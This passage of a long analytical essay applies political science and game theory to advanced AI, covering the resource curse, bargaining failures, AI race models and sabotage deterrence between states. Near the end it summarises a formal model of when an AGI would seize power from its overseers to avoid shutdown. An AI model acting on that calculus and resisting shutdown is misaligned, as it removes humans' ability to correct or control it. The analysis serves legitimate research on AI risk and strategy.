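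The view that fear makes rulers cruel has more trouble explaining Leopold II. His throne in Belgium was safe, and he ruled the Congo as personal property from 1885 to 1908 without ever going there. His agents took hostages and mutilated people to force villages to collect rubber, and he spent much of the profit on palaces and monuments. He was willing to let a great many people die for luxuries. Greed explains this, as Herd argues, but the case also shows how little a secure and comfortable man cared about people he never met. A ruler with the same indifference would have no reason to help people once they were useless to him. Leopold lost the Congo because journalists, missionaries and foreign governments exposed what was happening there, but a sole controller of the world would face no foreign governments.

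### Rulers who do not need their subjects

Most rulers have needed their subjects to work, pay taxes and fight, so they have had selfish reasons to keep them healthy and educated. Rulers funded by oil or minerals need their subjects much less. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that a government with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives citizens less reason to demand a say, and that it can buy support and pay for a large security force. This is part of what researchers call the resource curse.

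Equatorial Guinea is an extreme example, and the strongest evidence against the hope that a ruler with plenty of money will share it because he can easily afford to. After companies found large offshore oil fields in the 1990s, it became one of Africa's richest countries per person. President Teodoro Obiang, who has ruled since 1979, and his family grew extremely wealthy, while the government spent little on health and schools and many people remained poor.

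Researchers dispute how general the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Poor and badly governed countries may depend more on resources because they produce little else. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the harm appears in the data after about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profit, so governments had less oil money to use against their citizens.

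Researchers also disagree about whether natural resources slow economic growth. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found in the 1990s that resource exporters grew more slowly, but Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte later argued that dependence on resources is often a result of bad policy and that having resources in the ground is good for growth. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik offer a compromise, a model in which resources help countries whose institutions reward production and harm those whose institutions reward grabbing. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have benefited enormously. On this view, the effect of resources depends mostly on who controls the government when the money arrives.

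The Gulf monarchies also complicate the comparison. Qatar and Kuwait give their citizens free health care, education and well-paid government jobs, although the rulers hardly need their work. But about nine in ten people in Qatar are foreigners, who do most of the work and receive far less, so the country seems to show only in part the cheap generosity Herd expects. Gulf rulers also have reasons other than goodwill to be generous. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending, which a ruler safe from protest would not have needed to do.

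In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this reasoning to AI. They expect companies to automate junior jobs first and then work upwards until people at every level are unnecessary. Governments would get their income from AI companies and data centres, much as oil states get theirs from wells, and would lose their selfish reasons to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them. In their argument, this could happen without anyone being malicious. Ordinary people would lose their bargaining power because going on strike would have no effect if nobody needed their work.

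An example with invented numbers illustrates where this argument and Herd's disagree. Suppose a ruler takes 40% of what people produce, and each dollar spent on schools eventually raises production by three dollars. The ruler gets back $1.20 for every dollar spent, so even a selfish ruler will build schools. If AI does all the work, the ruler gets nothing back and will build schools only out of goodwill. Herd accepts this but expects a little goodwill to be enough in a vastly richer economy.

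Both could therefore be right about incentives, and the outcome would depend on whether the ruler had at least a little goodwill towards ordinary people. The resource curse can't settle this, because no oil state has been rich enough for its ruler to give everyone a good life at no noticeable cost. Equatorial Guinea, with only about a million people, came fairly close, and the result was discouraging.

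### What no ruler has had

A sole controller of an obedient ASI would have lasting security, no need for anyone else's labour, and a truthful adviser far more capable than any human. No ruler has had all three, and most have had none.

| | Secure | No need of others' work | Reliable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maner and Mead's leaders with fixed positions | For one session | No | Partly |
| Bendahan and colleagues' leaders | For the whole game | Yes | Yes |
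| Mao in 1959 | No | No | No |
| Leopold II in the Congo | For about 20 years | No | Partly |
| Rulers of oil states | No | Mostly | Partly |

The closest match to a sole, permanent controller of advanced AI comes from the money-sharing games played by Swiss business students. The leaders in these games couldn't lose their position, needed nothing from their followers and knew exactly how each choice would affect everyone. They became more selfish as their power grew. But generosity cost them real money, they had only a few minutes, and the worst they could do was make another student slightly poorer. Someone with unlimited wealth and centuries to reflect might behave quite differently.

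Any prediction about such a ruler is therefore an extrapolation, and the evidence points in both directions. Threats explain a good deal of cruelty, so removing them should prevent some of it. But threats, rivals and the need for workers have also forced rulers to treat people better, and those pressures would disappear at the same time. Herd's optimism is justified only if the first effect is much larger than the second. No experiment or historical case measures their relative size under conditions like these.

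## Why rivals who would each govern well may still fight: game theory

Two governments might fight over who gets power even if each would rule decently afterwards. Research on rulers doesn't address this possibility, because it concerns what people do once they have power. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, explains how such a fight can happen when neither side is cruel or foolish.

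### War as a failed bargain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks what stops two sides from making a bargain instead of fighting. War wastes resources, and they could avoid that loss by agreeing beforehand to the same division they would end up with after a war.

Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to war. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two states *cA* and *cB* as fractions of the sum, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *cA* and *p* + *cB*. This bargaining range is as wide as the two costs combined, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

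The absence of a world government explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute. Fearon finds two explanations convincing: states hide how strong they are, and they can't always trust each other to keep a deal. He is less persuaded by a third, that some stakes are impossible to divide. His analysis treats each state as a single rational person. It therefore leaves aside a cause he considers very important in practice, that leaders may start wars because soldiers and citizens suffer the harm.

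### Strength that is hard to count

If each side in the example is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. With these costs, the bargaining range disappears once both sides put their chances of winning above 70%.

If two rivals each expect to win a war, they can't both be right, so they would benefit from comparing what they know. But each side can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. A side that proves its strength may also lose the advantage it reveals. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's forces. Japan's leaders could not have changed Russian minds just by saying their army was good, and explaining how they planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

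AI makes this problem worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, which even experts measure poorly. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. The rival could not reveal the hack to strengthen its bargaining position, because the victim would then repair the systems. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict* adds that software costs almost nothing to copy, and that leaders might expect a war in computer networks to stay there. Both could make leaders expect smaller losses from war, which would narrow the bargaining range.

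Better information would not always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it grew more certain of what he wanted. In long civil wars, both sides usually come to know each other's strength well, yet they keep fighting. Inspectors who could measure each country's AI exactly might prevent a war caused by overconfidence, but some wars have other causes.

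### A prize that is hard to share

Sole control of an ASI looks like a prize that only one side can have. Fearon's historical example of such a prize is the Spanish throne. A dispute over it led to war between France and Prussia in 1870. The rival candidates could in principle have taken turns as king, though nobody would have accepted that. A lottery is another way to allocate such a prize, and Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

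Powell argues that indivisible stakes never explain a war by themselves, because the two sides could toss a coin for the prize instead. Suppose two states have an even chance of winning a war over a $100 prize that neither can divide, and fighting would cost each of them $20. The war is worth $30 to each state, while a coin toss is worth $50. But the loser of the toss still has an army and can fight anyway. If the United States and China tossed a coin for the only ASI, the loser would have to stand by while the winner became unbeatable. They would have no way to make the loser comply, so the obstacle to a peaceful settlement is a lack of trust rather than the indivisibility of the prize.

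### The promise that a stronger side would break

Trust is hardest to establish when power is about to shift. In an example with invented numbers, two states are dividing control of the future, which is worth 1 in total, and a war would reduce each state's payoff by 0.1. If they fought now, each would have a 0.5 chance of winning. But one of them, the leader, is about to build much better AI, which will raise its chance to 0.9.

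If the weaker state attacks now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it waits, the leader could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, and will never settle for less. The weaker state will then get at most 0.2 and possibly nothing. It therefore attacks, even though both states would prefer any split today that gave each between 0.4 and 0.6.

The leader might sincerely promise an equal split forever to avoid being attacked. But once its AI was ready, it could demand nearly everything, and no court could hold it to its word. Because of this commitment problem, the weaker state may attack first even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger.

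Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus. Here the leader's chance of winning rises by 0.4, while the surplus, which equals the two states' combined losses from war, is only 0.2. If the chance had risen only to 0.7, the weaker state could have hoped for as much as 0.4 later and might have waited. The speed of AI progress therefore matters a great deal, because the two sides can adjust their bargain as they go if a lead grows gradually.

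The leader could also compensate the weaker state in advance, by letting it have everything until the new AI is ready. In this example, that would work only if the period before the shift contained more than a quarter of all the value at stake. If the winner might rule for millions of years, that period contains almost none of the value. The prospect of lock-in therefore makes the commitment problem much harder to solve.

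A third option is for the leader to give its rivals some of what makes it strong, such as chips or model weights. European powers used to do something similar when a state that had gained territory allowed its rivals compensating gains. But a concession that changes the balance of power can invite further demands. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small Finnish islands to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both would have preferred to avoid. A government asked to close its largest data centre would also worry that agreeing would help its rival demand more.

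Historians disagree about how often such fears cause wars. A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon thinks German leaders' fear of Russia's growing strength in 1914 mainly made them more willing to run risks, and led to war only in combination with other causes.

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that this explanation doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The difficulty is hard to see in the illustration because it assumes that the winner takes everything. If bombing data centres only delayed the leader's AI by a year, the two states would soon face the same choice again, with more reason to hate each other.

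Shifts in power are also partly a matter of choice. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* cites work by political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that the most dangerous shifts come from decisions to arm. A state would often decide not to arm if a rival could see it arming and stop it by force. War becomes likely when the rival can't tell whether the state is arming and attacks on suspicion. This risk applies to AI research, which is easier to hide than an army.

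### How much goodwill would help

The calculation so far assumes that neither side sees any value in the other's rule. Suppose instead that each side values the other's complete control at *v*, where 0 means worthless and 1 means as good as its own control. Losing then matters less, and an attack is worthwhile only if (1 − *v*) × 0.4 is greater than 0.2, where 0.4 is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and 0.2 is the combined losses from war. With *v* = 0.6, the left side is 0.16, so an attack is no longer worthwhile.

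This result assumes that the leader will later offer the most generous terms it would still prefer to war. The table also shows what happens if the weaker state expects the leader to take everything.

| Value of the other's rule (*v*) | Attack now | Wait, and get the best terms | Wait, and lose all control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
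| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

If *v* is below 0.5, the weaker state attacks no matter what terms it expects. Between 0.5 and 0.8, its choice depends on how generous it expects the leader to be. Above 0.8, it would rather lose all control than fight.

Long-run benevolence prevents a war only if the rivals believe in it and want similar enough things. The weaker state acts on its own judgement of its rival, whether or not that judgement is correct. Even if the leader would govern superbly, the weaker state will attack if it rates that prospect at 0.3. Accurate beliefs do not prevent a war if the two sides' values differ too much. A secular democracy and a religious state could each treat everyone humanely by its own standards and still regard life under the other as a serious loss. The people who make the decision may also have personal reasons to rate rule by the rival low, since a president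 who would lose office or be put on trial has more at stake than most citizens.

### Making restraint believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes two difficulties. First, a penalty that would deter the United States from breaking a promise today may not deter it later, because AI could make the country so much richer and stronger. Second, the government's intentions may change. A new president may want different things, or the same president may become more ambitious as domination becomes possible. The experiments in which leaders became more selfish as their power grew would give a rival some reason to fear that a president would become more ambitious.

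Governments often make promises credible by making them publicly, so that breaking them would damage their reputation. But American voters might not punish their government for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if it gained from doing so. The penalty would also have to be enormous, because in the illustration a leader that had promised an equal split could gain up to another 0.5, half the value of the future, by breaking its word.

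Patell and Guest think that the United States would find it difficult to promise restraint credibly if everyone knew it was about to gain overwhelming power, but that real governments would be much less certain. Suppose the weaker state in the illustration thinks the leader's AI programme has only a 40% chance of success. If the programme fails, the two states remain equal and the weaker one could get up to 0.6. Waiting is then worth up to 0.44 (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6), slightly more than the 0.4 it would get by attacking. Modest reassurance could tip such a close decision. A rival that expected to catch up eventually would also need the promise of restraint to hold only for a while.

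### Racing to build AI first

Rivals can also cause a disaster by rushing, even if they never fight. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and μ, with every level equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

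Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. This 1 − *e* is the *v* of the war example, so the goodwill that makes a preventive attack less attractive also makes skimping on safety less tempting.

If there are *n* teams and none knows how skilled any team is, including itself, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ times the size of the cut, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. More rivals or more enmity reduce safety,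 while a larger μ increases it because cutting corners then does less to make up for a lack of skill.

The table shows the chance of disaster according to their formulas when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any skill level | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

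Information raises the danger because it shows teams when taking a risk would help them win. A team that knows it is weak will take more risk to make up for it. A leading team that knows a competitor is close behind can't be careful without endangering its lead, whereas it might have been careful if it knew nothing. But if skill matters little and enmity is low, making every team's skill public can be safer than having each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, because an unskilled and reckless team is then less likely to win.

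Later models changed who suffers from recklessness. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that ignores safety works faster but risks a setback that harms only itself. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides the race into many rounds, in which two teams share the market in proportion to their speed and a reckless team earns nothing if someone exposes it. If recklessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, it earns 60% of the market instead of 50%. Ignoring what the team saves on precautions, a chance of exposure above one in six outweighs that gain. This second model describes companies selling ordinary products better than it describes a race decided by a single win.

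Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states that must either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They allow a catastrophe to be far worse than losing to a rival. This does much the same work as lowering enmity. If a win is worth 1, a rival's win 0 and a catastrophe −1, the rival's win lies halfway between the other two, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.5 in the earlier model. The choice between pausing and racing makes more difference, because it allows four kinds of situation:

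- Both states fear catastrophe so much that each pauses whatever the other does.
- Both fear losing more, so both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each would pause if it trusted the other to do so, but would otherwise race.
- The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the weaker state races because this is its only chance to overtake.

A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller and when there is some uncertainty about whether anyone can build ASI at all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race when the shared risk is low but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in that model, which is almost the opposite of the earlier finding about information. The difference is plausible because ignorance helps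 teams that each choose once how careful to be, but it hurts rivals trying to confirm that the other is still holding back. Advice about secrecy therefore depends on whether the rivals have an agreement they need to verify.

Researchers disagree about what kind of game the race is, and these models depend on the answer. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this description because racing increases risks that would harm the racer too, and encourages the opponent to race. Others call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. Fearon thinks two states should easily solve a pure trust dilemma by talking. If he is right, a race that continues despite talks suggests that at least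 one side still prefers winning to a joint pause, or that neither can verify what the other is doing.

### Many holders and one surprise attack

Seth Herd is fairly optimistic about a single ruler but much more worried about a world with many holders of AGI. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he argues that the first AGIs will probably obey orders and be too weak to stop everyone else from building one without a high risk of failure or nuclear war. If nobody stops them, AGIs will spread to more and more people. Sooner or later one owner will tell an AGI to hide, perhaps underground or far from Earth, and to improve itself and build self-replicating factories until it has a weapon that works. Herd thinks whoever acts first will probably win.

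Herd describes this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players who get only one turn. His optimism about human nature helps little in such a world, because the worst owner matters more than the average one. Suppose each owner has a 1% chance of attacking in any given year. The chance that somebody attacks within a year is then about 5% with five owners and about 63% with a hundred.

After readers commented, Herd added that the danger now seemed so obvious that the first groups with AGI would probably try to stop others, even if that was risky. He hopes they will announce a worldwide ban on further development, share the benefits widely and enforce the ban with as little violence as possible. He thinks a handful of governments with ASI could coexist for some time, but not indefinitely unless the ASIs invent better ways to cooperate.

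People in AI safety call an action that stops all rival projects a "pivotal act". *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that the case for forcibly shutting down rivals is flawed and that institutions harm themselves by adopting it as a goal. The bargaining model suggests one way this could happen. A company or government that plans to shut down its competitors gives them a reason to attack while they still can, even if it intends to share the benefits afterwards.

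Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* specifies more precisely when an early strike would be necessary. Some way of fighting must favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and it must also be cheap or easy to conceal. Drone warfare, for example, would favour the more intelligent side if a slightly smarter AI with ten drones could beat a less intelligent one with a hundred. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, but they are expensive and require scarce uranium, so the world has been able to limit them to about nine countries. If anyone could make a nuclear explosion with cheap household materials, a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce.

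Tyre thinks these conditions will probably hold because attackers can choose where to attack. Even if defenders had an independent 95% chance of holding each of twenty possible fronts, they would hold all twenty only about 36% of the time. New inventions would also keep changing the balance between attack and defence, so any advantage for defenders might last only months.

One reader objected that Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to conquer it. German submarines had a great advantage over merchant ships for part of the First World War, but success at sea did not win the war on land. Tyre replied that Russia could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons if destruction were its aim, and that attackers usually want to take things rather than kill everyone. This reply defends the argument reasonably well if the attacker is an AI that doesn't care what survives. It is weaker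 if the attacker is a human controller, who would normally want a world left to rule, although Herd fears that someone might accept enormous destruction to avoid losing. It remains uncertain whether defence can generally keep up with attack, and Tyre agrees that an early strike would be less necessary if it could.

### Whether there is only one turn

People often escape a prisoner's dilemma by playing it repeatedly. Suppose two rivals each gain 3 a year in peace and 1 a year in open conflict, while a surprise attack brings the attacker 5 in the year it happens. If the victim survives and fights back from then on, the attacker gets 2 more than peace would have brought in the first year and 2 less in every later year. A rival who cares enough about the future will therefore keep the peace.

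But suppose the attack either destroys the victim, leaving the attacker with 5 every year, or fails and leads to permanent conflict. The attack is now worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above one half, however much the attacker cares about the future. Fearon makes the same point with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Repeated meetings can't make them trust each other, because a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate later.

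Herd's assumption of a single turn is therefore correct only if an attack is final. If a defeated side could still retaliate and reduce the winner's gain from 5 to less than 3 a year, attacking would never be worthwhile, even if it was certain to succeed. Having many rivals also offers some protection, because an attacker among nine powers must defeat the other eight. If it has an independent 90% chance against each, it beats them all only 43% of the time. More owners of AGI make an attack more likely, but they may also make it more likely to fail. This protection disappears if one new weapon works equally well against everyone.

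History provides some evidence against the most pessimistic version. Fearon calculates that no peaceful agreement is stable if striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Yet he finds no leaders who concluded that peace was impossible for this reason, even in July 1914, when many believed strongly in the advantage of attacking. They had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. An ASI might create a much larger advantage than any army of 1914, so the precedent is only mildly reassuring.

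*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) examines a related choice, whether an AGI seizes power from the people who oversee it. The AGI earns *r* in each period, values each later period at a fraction γ of the one before, and faces a probability *p* of shutdown per period. If it cooperates, its expected total is *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)). If it seizes power, it loses *C* and one period's earnings but is then safe from shutdown forever, for a total of γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*.

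With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, cooperation is worth about 50*r* and seizing power is worth 99*r* minus the cost. The AGI therefore attacks unless doing so would cost nearly 49 periods of earnings. With γ = 0.9 and the same risk, it would not attack even if the attack were free. Caring about the future usually supports cooperation in repeated games, but it favours attack when one victory would bring permanent safety. If the risk fell to 0.1%, an AGI with γ = 0.99 would attack only if the cost was below about eight periods of earnings, so credible assurances of safety would still help.

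Saklakov also proves that no stable peace exists in the model if attacking leaves the AGI no worse off overall, because the humans would anticipate the attack and try to shut the AGI down first. This result is about an AI with goals of its own, so it doesn't apply directly to rival people whose AIs obey them. In the model, a takeover always succeeds and the probability of shutdown is fixed, so the humans can't become less likely to shut the AGI down when it behaves well. The model also leaves out bargaining, which is the subject of Fearon's puzzle. Saklakov discusses competition among several AGIs but proves nothing about it. The formulas are most useful for showing why a ruler who expects to live for millennia might find a small yearly risk from rivals intolerable.

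### AI that could bind its owner

Commitment problems exist because nobody can enforce a deal against the stronger side. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might allow countries to make binding commitments. The jointly designed, armed AI that Finnveden and colleagues proposed would be one way. In the war example, the two states could have such an AI enforce an equal split, starting before the leader's chance of winning rose to 0.9. The weaker state would then have no reason to attack, and the leader would keep 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it could expect from a war.

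The AI's loyalty to the treaty would have to be verified, and each side would have to be unable to retrain it, replace it or build something stronger in secret. The AI would also have to be ready before the balance of power shifted. If the technology for trustworthy enforcement arrived a year after the technology for winning, it would be too late to stop a preventive attack.

An intent-aligned AI, which always does what its controller wants, also can't stop the controller from breaking a promise, because it will carry out the new order as faithfully as the old one. To bind its controller, an AI would have to disobey at least the order to break the promise. Perfectly obedient AI could even make the commitment problem worse, because it would replace the officers and officials who might have refused to break a treaty.

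Patell and Guest's proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification for how a model should behave, and using hardware to prevent AI from having certain capabilities. A specification is easy to introduce, but its owner can rewrite it. Hardware restrictions would be harder to reverse, though a country with a superintelligence might find a way to replace the hardware. Patell and Guest also discuss more speculative devices, such as holding something in escrow, and guarantees that would make an attack on rivals very difficult or impossible. Such measures don't have to be perfect if they last until the rivals catch up or reach a better agreement.

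The ability to make binding commitments could also cause wars, because states can commit themselves to threats as well as promises. In the earlier example of two states dividing $100, suppose one irreversibly instructs its AI to go to war unless it receives $60. The other does best to accept $40, which is more than the $30 it could expect from fighting. But each state has the same reason to commit first. If both give the instruction without knowing that the other has done so, their demands add up to $120, and their AIs will start a war that neither state wanted.

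## Sabotage, deterrence and preventive war between states with AGI

States that can't trust each other's promises can still threaten each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that threats of sabotage could stop any state from gaining sole control. If the United States came close to building an ASI that could dominate China, China would cripple the project, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. Each would foresee this, so neither would try. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

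Under MAIM, a country would sabotage an AI project before the project could do any harm, whereas under MAD it strikes back after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states could move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

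The attacks would form an escalation ladder, with severe measures used only if milder ones failed. A state might secretly spoil a rival's training run, then launch open cyberattacks, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such mutual threats may arise by default. It adds that they would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects.

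### Seeing a bid for dominance in time

A threat needs a red line, an act that will trigger the response. Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. He expects this to take months and to be visible to spies. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that a rival would have almost no time left by then, because some researchers think the process could run too fast for anyone to respond. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. The speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic fits this worry, because it came gradually and it would be hard to name a day when a foreign government should have acted.

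Even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools. Foreign spies know even less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because without inspections the state wouldn't know when to carry out the threat.

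Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have automated research taking months to years to reach ASI. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Unlike a national blackout, however, an automated research programme's progress might be visible only to the people running it.

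Poor visibility makes false alarms likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival makes a real bid for dominance in 2% of years, and that a spy agency notices 90% of these bids but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false, because years without a bid are far more common. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near paranoia. Mazarr repeats that warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could lead to a mistaken attack, but they blame the race to ASI, which they say would create the same danger even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

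### What sabotage could achieve

If an attacker corrupts a model during training, the developers can restore an earlier saved version. Damaging the hardware is difficult. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They add that a state could prevent such an attack if it reached superintelligence beforehand.

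Hendrycks and Khoja think these critics underestimate how exposed AI development is. Frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but it would have to divert time and money from the race.

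The value of a delay depends on the gap between the rivals. If the leader is six months from ASI and the follower nine, delaying the leader by two months leaves it ahead, but delaying it by four puts the follower in front. The follower would then be the obvious target for the next attack. Stealing a rival's model might work as well as a destructive attack. A commenter who defended MAIM pointed out that theft also narrows the gap and is much less likely to kill anyone.

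Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that an attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the consequences unacceptable even if the attempt succeeds. Abecassis argues that MAIM relies on denial, but that sabotage would probably only cause delay. A government that expected ASI to bring permanent dominance would be unlikely to give up because of a delay, so its rival would have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets outside the AI industry. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr similarly argue that the worst sabotage would do is end a state's AI programme, and that stopping the programme to avoid sabotage has the same result, so the state might as well continue and hope to escape sabotage.

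Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would help even against such a state. The state would have to spend heavily on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods, and if it refused all inspections and fortified its data centres, others would learn what it intended. This is a reasonable case that the threat would slow a rival down, but it is weaker than the original claim that nobody would make the attempt.

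### Keeping the fight small

The target of a sabotage attack can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point to the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Bombing a data centre to stop an AI from being trained would also break a strong norm, since governments treat such training as ordinary business.

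Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. But the two governments would have to agree on which of them was the aggressor, and each would probably accuse the other.

Wildeford and Delaney also worry that a country might not know who had attacked it, because AI could imitate another state's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja think this hardly matters, since the fear of sabotage can deter a project whoever the saboteur is. Sabotage does delay a project whoever is behind it, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want mild attacks to warn a rival that worse will follow. A government that doesn't know who attacked it, or why, can't heed that warning. A third country could even attack both sides to start a fight between them.

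Critics have proposed opposite remedies. Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Outsiders can watch factories and data centres more easily than software, but an earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits. Mazarr would have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and then spread out and defend their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

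This contradicts MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and might even leave out the strongest cybersecurity. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Mazarr replies that the Cold War stayed peaceful because each side's forces could survive an attack, not because each was always ready to attack first.

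Which policy is safer depends mainly on how suddenly a decisive lead could appear. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If so, a rival would have years to catch up and little need to attack, so protecting data centres would calm both sides. If a lead could become decisive within months, protection would remove the rival's last means of stopping the leader. The most dangerous period might then be while the leader was still building its defences, because the rival would know that it would lose the chance to strike once they were finished.

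### How likely a strike is

Delaney estimates probabilities for a scenario in which the United States leads and China responds. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds ASI. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25%.

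| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
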